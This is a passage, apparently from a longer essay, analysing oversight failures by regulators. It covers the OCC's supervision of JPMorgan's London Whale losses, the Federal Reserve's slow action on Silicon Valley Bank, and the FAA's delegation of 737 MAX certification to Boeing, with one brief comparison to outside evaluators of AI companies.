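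The clearest warning concerned value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period with a given probability. In January 2012 the portfolio's growth pushed this figure above the bank-wide limit for four consecutive days. The unit planned to switch to a new model on 27 January, which was expected to cut its measured risk by 44 per cent without making its positions any safer. The bank emailed the OCC about the breach, the planned switch and the expected cut in measured risk.

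The bank left the unit's limit unchanged. If a new model reduces measured risk to 56 per cent of its old level, traders can hold about 1.8 times as much (1 ÷ 0.56) before they reach the same limit. An OCC examiner said the limit should have changed with the model, but the bank wanted to wait until it had revised all the unit's limits, and the OCC did not object. The OCC had advance notice of the new model, and it had a legal ground to intervene because the bank had not obtained the approval it needed.

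On 10 May the bank abandoned the model, which depended on manual data entry and contained calculation errors. It then revised the unit's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

According to an internal audit report that the OCC received in March, the unit planned to expand its derivatives book to at least $47 billion, which contradicted what Wilmot had said in January. The examiner who read the report set it aside, partly because it was out of date and partly because Wilmot had orally assured him otherwise. He did not ask the bank about the discrepancy.

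These lapses probably resulted partly from how the OCC divided its work. Its capital markets team at the bank had a leader and ten staff, who spent most of their time on the Investment Bank because it held more assets. The OCC considered the derivatives desk a low-risk hedging operation. It had no derivatives specialist on the team for the Chief Investment Office until about April 2012, and it never asked the derivatives experts in its London office to examine the unit's traders there. The capital markets team was much like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal. But the OCC based its view of the desk as low-risk on the bank's own description, and the breach reports could have corrected that view.

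### Assurances in April

On Friday 6 April 2012, Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a JPMorgan trader in London was making trades large enough to distort the market. Traders had nicknamed him the London Whale. The OCC asked the bank for an explanation. On Monday 9 April, Drew and others told regulators that they were not worried about the position.

The next day the bank sent a table of selected positions without any profit, loss or risk figures, which examiners later called useless. The covering email described the portfolio as a dedicated hedge, although the table showed that it was a net seller of protection. Internally, the unit reported a loss of $6 million for that day. Ninety minutes later, after a confrontation between two traders, it changed the figure to about $400 million. One trader later said that staff had been scared to hide such a large loss now that the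 trades were public. The OCC saw neither figure because it was not receiving the unit's daily figures at the time.

On 13 April Braunstein told investors that the positions were "fully transparent to the regulators", but the bank had never disclosed them in its regular reports to the OCC. Three days later the bank gave regulators a 13-page presentation that put the first-quarter loss at $580 million, although its records showed $719 million. By the day of the presentation, the loss for the year had reached $1.25 billion.

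On 19 April an examiner asked about the limits. The portfolio had exceeded the limit on its sensitivity to small changes in the price of protection for 71 days, and was 1,074 per cent over it. The unit's market risk officer, Peter Weiland, replied that the bank would replace that limit with "something more sensible". The OCC accepted this, and on 23 April an internal email listed the matter as closed. Two days later the examiners received a weekly summary that put the unit's losses at $1.4 billion. The examiner who usually read it was on holiday, and his staff missed the number.

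The bank did not contact the OCC about the portfolio again until 4 May, when two executives telephoned to report a loss of about $1.6 billion. The bank's records that day put the loss at $2.3 billion. Its quarterly filing was due within the week, and on 10 May it told the public that it had lost $2 billion. Thomas Curry, who had become head of the OCC three days after the first press stories, told a hearing in June that the agency's "interest and concern intensified" as the losses grew (Los Angeles Times, 2012), but the email of 23 April does not fit that description.

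### The bank's account and the OCC's

JPMorgan maintained that the portfolio was a hedge, and Dimon told senators that it had "morphed" into something that created new risks. The bank could not produce documents showing which loans or investments the portfolio was meant to protect. It said it had believed the false prices were good-faith valuations until June 2012, when its own investigators listened to the traders' phone calls and heard them disparaging the figures they were reporting. In July it added $660 million to the first-quarter loss. British rules require firms to tape calls about trading, and these recordings did more to establish the truth about the prices than any report the bank chose to send.

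Some of the bank's senior people seem to have been poorly informed. John Hogan, its chief risk officer, said he had not known the size of the portfolio before April. At a meeting on 9 May he denied that the unit had mispriced its contracts, and he may have believed it. But the bank already had evidence to the contrary, because trading partners had been challenging the unit's prices since March, in disputes over as much as $690 million of collateral. In February one of the bank's own risk measures had projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year, very close to the eventual result, and staff in the unit dismissed the projection as "garbage".

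The OCC told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that it did not think the bank had deliberately set out to mislead it with the profit-and-loss reports, but one of its examiners said the bank had lied to its regulator by withholding what it knew about the mispricing. The missing monthly reports look more like neglect than deception, given how easily the OCC obtained them. The April presentation is harder to excuse, because the bank's records already contained the correct loss figure when it gave regulators a lower one.

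The OCC was fairly blunt about its own part in an internal review finished in October 2012. The review concluded that the portfolio had been "obscure but not hidden", and that examiners had failed to pursue the breaches and had let the bank submit aggregated figures. On 11 May, the head of large-bank supervision had written to Curry that the losses were an embarrassment for the bank's leaders and not a safety issue. He was right that the bank could afford them, since it earned $21.3 billion that year even after the loss. Curry asked in reply whether the losses were not a little more than an embarrassment, and ordered the review.

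### Fines and repairs

In July 2012 the OCC lowered its rating of the bank's management. Over the year it sent the bank six letters containing 20 matters that the bank had to correct, and in January 2013 it issued a formal order, with the bank's consent, to change the bank's risk management. The bank committed, among other things, to bring positions back within their limits promptly after a breach, which had already been its policy before the losses.

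In September, the OCC (2013) fined the bank $300 million, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $200 million each, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined it £137.6 million. The fines totaled $920 million, according to American Banker's *Regulators Hit JPMorgan with $920M in 'Whale' Fines*. The Federal Reserve imposed its penalty partly because the bank had not told the Fed or the bank's own directors about weaknesses that managers had already found in its risk systems.

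The fines equalled about 4 per cent of the bank's 2012 profit. They probably did little to change whether the gain from hiding information outweighed the expected penalty, because the bank as a whole did not gain from hiding anything. Its trading loss was nearly seven times the fines, and an honest report in January might have made it much smaller. The traders, and perhaps some of their managers, benefited from delay because they could hope that prices would recover before anyone looked. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also criticised the OCC for imposing no immediate penalty in the spring, when the bank was slow to answer questions. A penalty then would have come while the answers could still have been useful.

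The OCC assigned more staff to the bank, including derivatives specialists, and accepted all six recommendations of its internal review. Examiners would periodically check the reports of individual trading desks for inconsistencies in the information sent to senior management, examine banks' capital models on their own initiative, and follow up more strictly on corrections they had ordered. At the Chief Investment Office, they started over and made the bank support every claim about the unit with basic records.

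### The examinations the Federal Reserve planned

The Federal Reserve also supervised JPMorgan, because it oversees the holding company that owns the bank. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York does this work on its behalf, and had suspected for years that the Chief Investment Office needed attention. It planned a review of the unit's trading for the bank's own profit in 2008 and an examination of its governance and risk management in 2010. In 2009, a team from across the Federal Reserve System recommended a full examination. *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014), a report by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, found that none of this work took place and that the New York Fed never raised the plans with the OCC.

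The New York Fed was short of people during the financial crisis, and JPMorgan looked healthier than its rivals. In 2011 the New York Fed also replaced nearly its whole team at the bank. Only two members stayed, and neither had worked on the unit's governance or market risk. The new team had about six weeks to take over. The departing examiners took their knowledge with them, much as the thrift supervisors who resigned in 1983 had, though this time the regulator had chosen to move its staff.

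Poor relations between the New York Fed and the OCC made things worse. New York Fed staff described the OCC as territorial, and several recalled that it had refused to let them join one of its examinations of the unit. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General concluded that a shortage of staff should have made the New York Fed more eager to share its concerns with the OCC. The law requires the Fed to rely on a bank's main supervisor as far as possible, which is reasonable only if that supervisor hears about the risks. The inspector general could not say whether any of the examinations would have found the weaknesses behind the loss.

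Superiors at the Fed may also have kept some of its examiners at JPMorgan from getting bank information. ProPublica's *Secret Tapes Hint at Turmoil in New York Fed Team Monitoring JPMorgan* draws on recordings that Carmen Segarra, an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs, secretly made in early 2012. In the recordings, a New York Fed manager says that some specialists at JPMorgan could not get bank information because the head of their own team would not allow it. A former examiner told ProPublica that the team leader had to clear every meeting and document request. Neither the manager nor the former examiner worked on the JPMorgan team, and the New York Fed did not answer detailed questions, so this evidence is weaker than the inspector general's.

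### What working inside the bank provided

Having examiners on site gave the OCC quick access to people and documents. They could call a meeting with the unit's managers, get a missing report the same afternoon and, after 4 May, meet the bank every day. Being on site did not always make them timid. When the heads of the bank's risk divisions turned up unannounced at a junior examiner's meeting in early 2012 and attacked his findings one after another, the OCC still issued its letter largely as he had drafted it. But the arguments used up time and goodwill. The examiner in charge said the bank very commonly contested findings, and executives had once shouted at his staff and called them stupid.

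Being on site did not let the examiners see the trades. American Banker's *Did JPMorgan Chase Capture the New York Fed and OCC?*, summarising a *New York Times* report, notes that none of the embedded examiners worked in the Chief Investment Office's premises in London or New York before the loss. Working there might not have helped much. OCC officials told Senate investigators that they rarely looked at individual positions and could not see them without making a specific request. Derivatives positions are entries in the bank's computers, so without the right to look them up for themselves, examiners in the building saw roughly what they could have seen from an office across town. When the OCC asked for every position in May, the bank sent a list of 60,000 in a format that examiners could not analyse.

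The bank therefore largely decided what the OCC could know about the portfolio, apart from outside evidence such as other traders noticing its effect on prices and trading partners disputing its valuations. The subcommittee recommended that regulators require banks to identify every large portfolio containing derivatives and send detailed results for each, and that regulators search once a year for any a bank had left out. Such a search would have made it harder for a portfolio to escape notice by changing its name, but it would not have made anyone read the breach reports, which the bank sent on time for more than a year. Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies face the same question of whether they can look things up themselves or have to ask.

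## Silicon Valley Bank in 2023: supervisors who knew and did not force a change

JPMorgan stopped sending the OCC some of its reports before its losses in 2012. Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank whose customers were mostly technology and life-science companies, kept its supervisors much better informed, and it still failed on 10 March 2023. Federal Reserve examiners had told it repeatedly that it was badly run. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

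Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, ordered the review three days after the bank failed. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) says that Fed staff who had not supervised the bank wrote it in under seven weeks, with full access to the files and the benefit of hindsight. The Fed also published many of the supervisors' letters to the bank, which it normally keeps confidential.

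### Two weaknesses

The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, as investors put money into start-ups and the start-ups deposited it. Federal insurance covers $250,000 per depositor, and most of these accounts were far larger. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* puts the uninsured share of deposits at 94 per cent. A company with $10 million in a shaky bank has a strong reason to withdraw it before other customers do, and many of these companies shared investors, so they were likely to hear bad news at the same time.

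The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which were safe from default but lost value when interest rates rose. If a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond that yields 1.5 per cent a year, and new bonds then yield 4.5 per cent, a buyer will pay only about $76 for the old one. A bank still gets its $100 back if it can wait ten years, but it may have to sell at $76 if its depositors are leaving. When rates rose in 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's unrealised losses grew until they exceeded its capital. It had hedging contracts that would have protected its income as rates rose, but its managers were more worried that falling rates would reduce profits. It began removing the hedges in March 2022 and had removed the last of them by July.

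On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. The next day depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after, together about 85 per cent of all deposits. Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days before it failed in 2008. California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on the morning of 10 March.

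### What the supervisors had written down

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and the California regulator jointly supervised Silicon Valley Bank. Examiners could issue two grades of formal finding, a "matter requiring attention" and the more urgent "matter requiring immediate attention". The Federal Reserve's review lists each open finding by date, and its chapter *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* summarises the examiners' letters to the bank. Several findings concerned liquidity, a bank's ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it.

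| Date | What supervisors recorded |
|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | Examiners see breaches of the bank's own limit on long-term interest-rate risk, but make no formal finding |
| 3 May 2021 | Annual ratings: liquidity "strong", everything else "satisfactory" |
| 2 November 2021 | Six findings on liquidity, two of them urgent, including unrealistic stress tests and poor plans for raising cash in an emergency |
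| 31 May 2022 | Three urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| 17 August 2022 | First downgrade in at least five years: management "less than satisfactory", liquidity still satisfactory |
| 15 November 2022 | One finding on interest-rate risk: the bank's models are unreliable |
| 1 December 2022 | Memo to senior Fed officials: clients have moved out a net $49 billion this year, and liquidity is the bank's greatest exposure in a recession |
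| 14 February 2023 | Briefing to the Fed's Board: the bank is an example of a large firm with "significant safety and soundness risks" |

Supervisors issued their first liquidity findings 16 months before the bank failed. They issued their only finding on interest rates four months before the failure, about two years after examiners saw the breaches.

From July 2022, a Fed rule required the bank to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress. By the end of August, the bank's own stress test showed it was about $18 billion short. Both the bank and its supervisors called this an "operational" shortfall, meaning the bank owned the bonds but had not arranged ways to turn enough of them into cash quickly. The Fed's reviewers considered it an apparent breach of the rule that should have led to an urgent finding.

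In October the bank changed the test's assumptions, which cut the cash it needed by roughly $13 billion. In April it had already made its interest-rate risk look smaller by assuming that deposits would stay longer. JPMorgan's new risk model had similarly made the risk of its derivatives look smaller. The supervisors knew about the October changes and planned to assess them in a 2023 review.

That review was under way when the bank failed. In its worst case, $27 billion more in deposits would leave within 30 days than the bank assumed. The actual run took two days. So the supervisors had most of the facts and understood what kind of danger the bank was in, but not how quickly a run could happen.

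### From a finding to an order

A finding carries no penalty by itself, but supervisors can lower a bank's rating if it reveals a serious weakness. For banks with more than $100 billion of assets, a rating of "Deficient-1" for governance, liquidity or capital creates a presumption that the Fed will take informal enforcement action, such as a memorandum of understanding in which the bank agrees to correct listed problems. If that fails or the problem is grave, the Fed can issue a formal order, which it can enforce in court and with fines. Silicon Valley Bank received neither a memorandum nor a formal order.

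The first delay was over the bank's rating. The bank had moved to the Fed's large-bank programme in February 2021, and by that autumn its new supervisors were considering a Deficient-1 rating for governance. The previous supervisors had rated the bank satisfactory only months earlier, and officials in San Francisco and Washington decided they did not yet have enough evidence to reverse that rating. Washington staff agreed to delay the new rating until August 2022. In the meantime, the bank started removing its hedges.

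Drafting the memorandum then took more than seven months. Supervisors in San Francisco, two groups of staff in Washington and the California regulator all had a say in the text, and they considered whether upcoming examinations might add to it. The San Francisco supervisors could not act alone because enforcement against a bank of that size needs approval from Board staff. The draft was being sent to the California regulator for another round of review on the day the bank failed.

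An earlier memorandum might not have saved the bank. The draft memorandum covered oversight by the directors and the bank's programmes for risk, technology, liquidity, outside suppliers and internal audit. The bank would probably have responded with project plans, since its board often treated supervisors' findings as a compliance exercise. The Fed's reviewers thought supervisors could have recommended stronger measures alongside their findings of May 2022, including limits on how much risk the bank took while it fixed the problems.

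The timing mattered at least as much as the wording. In November 2021, interest rates had not yet begun to rise, so the bank could have obeyed an order to shorten its bond portfolio or keep its hedges fairly cheaply. A year later, selling the bonds meant taking the losses that eventually frightened depositors. Gujarat's extra inspections also found violations without leading to much punishment or change, but waiting a year does not make it much more expensive for a factory to install a filter.

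### Why they waited

In his covering letter to the Federal Reserve's (2023) review, Barr called the bank's failure "a textbook case of mismanagement". Executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns and took no account of risk. The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, and the reviewers found no evidence that managers had told the full board about years of breaches of the interest-rate limit. These failures show why the bank needed supervising, but they don't explain why its supervisors were slow, since catching bad management is much of their job.

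Barr's review also blamed looser rules. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which strict standards automatically apply to a bank, and the Fed relaxed its own requirements the following year. Under the old rules the bank would have had to hold a minimum stock of easily sold assets, and it would have been about 9 per cent short in December 2022 and 17 per cent short in February 2023. It would also have had to count some of its unrealised losses, which would have lowered its regulatory capital by $1.9 billion.

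It is hard to know how much a stricter rule would have achieved, because supervisors did not enforce the liquidity rule the bank was already breaking. But the assumptions in the old, stricter rule were fixed, so the bank could not have reduced its shortfall by adjusting a model.

There is better evidence that the changes delayed closer supervision of the bank. The Fed raised the threshold for its large-bank programme from $50 billion to $100 billion, which put off that supervision by at least three years. While the bank was in the regional programme, one examiner typically covered liquidity, interest rates and investments together, and scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020. When specialists finally examined its liquidity in August 2021, they finished in less than two weeks and found basic faults that would matter at a bank of any size.

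The reviewers also attributed the supervisors' inaction to a change of culture under Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no written policy required this. In 2021 staff told Silicon Valley Bank to expect a memorandum about its technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

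Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's old post, hired the consultancy Starling to review the collapse again. Starling's preliminary findings are that supervisors knew or should have known of the main weaknesses by March 2022, and that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Quarles caused the delay (NBC Palm Springs, *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse*, 2026). Starling blames unclear authority and a longstanding "culture of risk aversion", in which staff felt safer doing nothing unless they were certain. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the Fed's inspector general had not blamed Quarles either, but had accepted that the looser rules reduced scrutiny of the bank while it had between $50 billion and $100 billion of assets.

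Supervisors had a habit of delay before 2018. The Federal Reserve cites an outside study from 2009 that criticised a consensus-driven culture. It also cites a 2011 inspector general's report on 35 failed banks, which found that many examiners had identified the main risks but had not forced the banks to deal with them in time. The dropped memorandum of 2021 is still fairly direct evidence of extra pressure under Quarles.

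There are reasons to doubt the independence of both reviews. Barr's came from inside the Fed, the institution it judged. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators pointed out that Bowman had voted for the 2019 changes and that Starling appeared to have close connections to Quarles. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reports that some former Fed employees refused to take part in Starling's inquiry. Bowman announced its findings without releasing the full report. These doubts make it more telling that both reviews conclude that supervisors saw serious problems and acted too slowly.

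A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners had relied on findings without ranking them or aiming them at the risks that brought the bank down. The list of open findings partly supports this. Thirteen of the 31 concerned technology, data or information security, six concerned liquidity and only one concerned interest rates. The interest-rate finding was not marked urgent, although one on how the bank managed its vendors was. Supervisors had also postponed a full examination of interest-rate risk to the third quarter of 2023 to make time for governance and liquidity.

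Supervisors did, however, keep following up the liquidity findings, and in December 2022 they told senior officials that liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure. Yet they rated liquidity satisfactory to the end. The low governance rating, the sort of judgement about process that critics distrust, led supervisors to begin the memorandum.

### New limits on examiners

Bowman largely accepted the critics' case when she took over supervision in 2025. That October, the Fed told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not be distracted by procedures and paperwork. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced that guidance in April 2026. Examiners may now make a formal finding about a threat to a bank's safety only if the problem has caused significant financial harm or would create "a significant probability of significant harm".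 An enforcement action over an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal" probability of abnormal harm, where abnormal means substantially higher than significant. The vice chair can grant exceptions. Smaller matters become observations, which do not bind the bank.

If a bank finds a problem itself and promptly starts to fix it, examiners will normally record that as an observation too. This gives banks less reason to hide problems. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine judges in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) that the principles on balance favour the banks. Examiners must also generally rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that it has fixed a problem, unless they have judged those auditors ineffective. Examiners did not judge Silicon Valley Bank's internal auditors ineffective until May 2022.

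Under the new standard, examiners could still have cited the bank's bond losses. One of the memo's examples of significant harm is a loss that would leave a bank less than well capitalised at market value, and these losses were larger than the bank's capital. It is less clear that examiners could have made the governance findings, because officials agreed in 2022 that the bank's safety did not appear to be threatened. Without those findings, supervisors would have had to downgrade the bank's liquidity rating to trigger a memorandum, and they never downgraded it.

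The memo also tells examiners not to require banks to place collateral in advance at the discount window, the Fed's emergency lending facility, as a condition of borrowing there. This is in tension with Starling's finding that poor preparation to borrow there contributed to Silicon Valley Bank's failure.

The Fed has also reduced its supervisory workforce. The Independent's *Federal Reserve releases new guidance for bank oversight* (2025) reports a planned cut of about 30 per cent, mostly by not replacing people who leave. Barr, still a Fed governor, said the cut would impair supervisors' ability to act with "speed, force, and agility". The head of the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, welcomed the new guidance and argued that banks are most resilient when examiners put material risks ahead of "check-the-box compliance exercises".

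Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* reports that some examiners have taken the changes as advice to go easy on banks, and that several people said supervisors had sidelined examiners after banks complained to Bowman. The April memo invites banks to report failures to follow the new principles. That could discipline an unreasonable examiner, but it could also discourage one who is right and cannot yet prove it, like the San Francisco team in November 2021.

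The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation have made similar changes, finalising their own standards for unsafe practices and formal findings (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026, *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*). The Fed also plans to consider raising the asset thresholds for stricter rules and adjusting them every five years. Bowman argues that fixed thresholds catch banks that have merely grown with the economy. That is a fair point about most banks, but not about one that triples in size in two years.

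Bowman's other reforms address the delay more directly. Examiners now send monthly reports of unresolved concerns straight to senior officials. This would help when a concern is held up at lower levels, but senior officials received the December 2022 memo and the Board received the February 2023 briefing, and neither led to an order before the run.

The reorganisation Bowman announced in October 2026 would make it clearer who has to decide. Five regional leaders will each be responsible for all supervision in their region. The new regions will follow state boundaries and replace the current division of supervision among the 12 regional Reserve Banks. The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says* quotes her complaint that committees had become "a source for plausible deniability". In testimony published on 30 November, she again cited the Starling review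 to support the restructuring, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026). She expects to start interviewing for the five posts in early 2027.

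## Boeing's 737 MAX: a regulator that relied on the firm's own engineers

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors read the bank's files themselves and took too long to act on them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a stronger control right over Boeing, because no airline can carry passengers in a new airliner until the FAA certifies the design. But Boeing's own employees did most of the checking behind the FAA's decision. In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, the latest version of a 1967 airliner. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, false readings from a sensor set off flight-control software that kept pushing the nose down. The FAA officials who had decided how much training pilots needed did not know how powerful that software had become.

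### How the FAA delegates

An aircraft maker has to show that its design meets the safety rules, and the FAA has to confirm that it does. For more than 50 years the FAA has let qualified people outside the agency do part of its checking, and regulators in other countries do the same. The engineers who best understand a new flight computer usually work for the company that designed it, and the FAA could not easily hire enough of them to check every system itself.

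The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and each had a contact at the agency even if a manufacturer paid their salary. In 2005 it began delegating authority to the company instead, under a programme that took four years to introduce fully. Boeing chose and managed about 1,500 "authorized representatives", employees who judged on the FAA's behalf whether a system complied with its rules. Boeing managers and advisers handled most of the contact with the agency. FAA engineers had far fewer questions to answer as a result, but a representative who was worried about a design normally had to raise the concern inside Boeing.

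The fullest account of how this worked on the MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. The FAA had meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, about one for every 60 Boeing representatives. The FAA could still refuse the certificate, but much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority had passed to Boeing.

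Several people had already seen the risks of delegation. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that FAA staff who oversaw delegated work often found paperwork errors rather than threats to critical systems. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its own representatives, 39 per cent of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In February 2017 unions representing FAA engineers warned that checks made after certification were unlikely to catch unsafe features.

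### A more powerful MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them in a different position, which made the plane handle badly at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, then turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor near the nose showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

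Boeing first designed MCAS to act only at high speed, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and to move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. Its test pilots then found that the plane also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 the heads of the MAX programme approved a version that worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. Boeing did not analyse what would happen if part of the redesigned system failed.

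MCAS used only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it. It could also act again after the pilots had corrected it, and on the Indonesian flight it did so more than 20 times. Boeing had already built a safer version for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the controls.

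Boeing's own engineers raised the most important of these problems. In December 2015 one of the authorized representatives asked colleagues whether a failure of one sensor could trigger MCAS. The engineer raised the subject again in June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot's adjustments. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately if its data were faulty. At a review meeting a week later, Boeing's staff decided that other systems would react to a false reading and that they did not need to redesign MCAS.

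In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within about four seconds. Boeing's engineers recorded the result in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and no rule required anyone to.

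Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the stronger MCAS, told the committee he had not known that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had responded so slowly. He said he had relied on the advice of the programme's engineers. An FAA official who had asked Teal the right questions might therefore have received a sincere but badly mistaken answer.

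### What Boeing told the FAA about training

Boeing wanted airlines to move their pilots from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required it. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had an option on another 191, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million.

In 2013 Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. They worried that presenting it as new might bring a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS inside the company and describe it to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, which adjusted the stabiliser on earlier 737s. An authorized representative agreed to the plan.

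A separate part of the FAA, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training pilots needed. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after Boeing's managers had approved the stronger MCAS, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the group by email to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. Boeing argued that the system operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it when he sent the email. In January 2017 he also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from its list of differences between the MAX and the earlier 737.

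Other FAA staff did know that MCAS had changed. FAA personnel saw the stronger version operate during certification test flights, and Boeing mentioned its wider range in some communications with the agency. But these people worked in different offices, and nobody put all the information together. Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the change.

The FAA had also originally kept the right to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It gave Boeing the right to approve the first in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the second because of errors but, in the same decision, let Boeing approve the corrected version. The information had reached the FAA but not the officials who needed it, and two months before it certified the plane, the FAA gave up its best chance to find that gap.

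### Boeing's defence and the prosecutions

Boeing told the committee that it had never hidden MCAS. It said its employees had mentioned the system to the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines over many years, described it as new, and told the FAA that it now worked at low speeds. According to Boeing, the engineers and pilots who considered false sensor readings had concluded that a crew could handle them with well-understood techniques. Dennis Muilenburg, then the chief executive, said Boeing had left MCAS out of the training material because pilots needed to know how to fly the plane and did not need every detail of its systems.

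Much of this defence is true, and the FAA's draft review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had supplied but no breach of the rules. But it does not explain the 2013 meeting, where cost and extra scrutiny were recorded as reasons to play down MCAS. Nor does it cover the training officials, and Boeing abandoned it on that point in January 2021, when it admitted to conspiring to defraud the Aircraft Evaluation Group, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy* (2021). Two of Boeing's technical pilots had learned of the stronger MCAS in about November 2016 and kept it from the group. On that account, Forkner's first request to the FAA may have been an honest mistake, but he made the second one after he knew.

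The admission was part of a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge and later drop it if the company keeps to the terms. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, which the law firm Constantine Cannon (2021) breaks down as $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the families of the dead and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. PubKGroup, a news service on government contracting, reported that prosecutors did not require an independent monitor, partly because they judged that the misconduct was not pervasive. The House committee, which looked at the whole programme rather than only at two pilots, had described a "culture of concealment".

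Prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud later in 2021. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that the government had made him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him after a short deliberation. The verdict does not necessarily contradict Boeing's admission. A company may admit a conspiracy to settle a case, while a jury has to be sure of what one man knew and intended, and on the MAX programme knowledge was so scattered that even the chief engineer lacked it.

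The case against Boeing ended without a conviction. In 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept an independent monitor, according to JURIST's *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case* (2024). A federal judge rejected that deal in December. The department then offered a new deal that required no guilty plea and let Boeing hire a compliance consultant instead of accepting a monitor. The judge thought dropping the charge was against the public interest, but he dismissed the case in November 2025 because he believed he had no power to refuse.

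### The missing bolts

By then the FAA had another Boeing failure to deal with, in manufacturing. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9, a longer version of the MAX, about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills the space for an emergency exit the airline does not need. The crew landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries.

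Four bolts meant to hold the door plug in place were missing. Workers had opened the plug in September 2023 at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, so that staff from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, could replace damaged rivets beside it. Nobody recorded that the workers had removed the bolts. ConsumerAffairs' *NTSB finds Boeing failures caused door plug blowout on 737 Max 9* explains that Boeing's quality inspectors therefore never checked the plug after workers closed it. Good Morning America reported that only one of the 24 people on the factory's door team had removed a door plug before.

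When investigators asked Boeing for a record of the work, the company could not find one. Like Railtrack's asset register, the record probably never existed, so no access right could have produced it. An FAA official reading the aircraft's file would have found nothing to question. In 2019 the FAA had also taken back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX planes, the final approval each plane needs before it can fly. The agency's own staff therefore approved the Alaska plane with its bolts missing.

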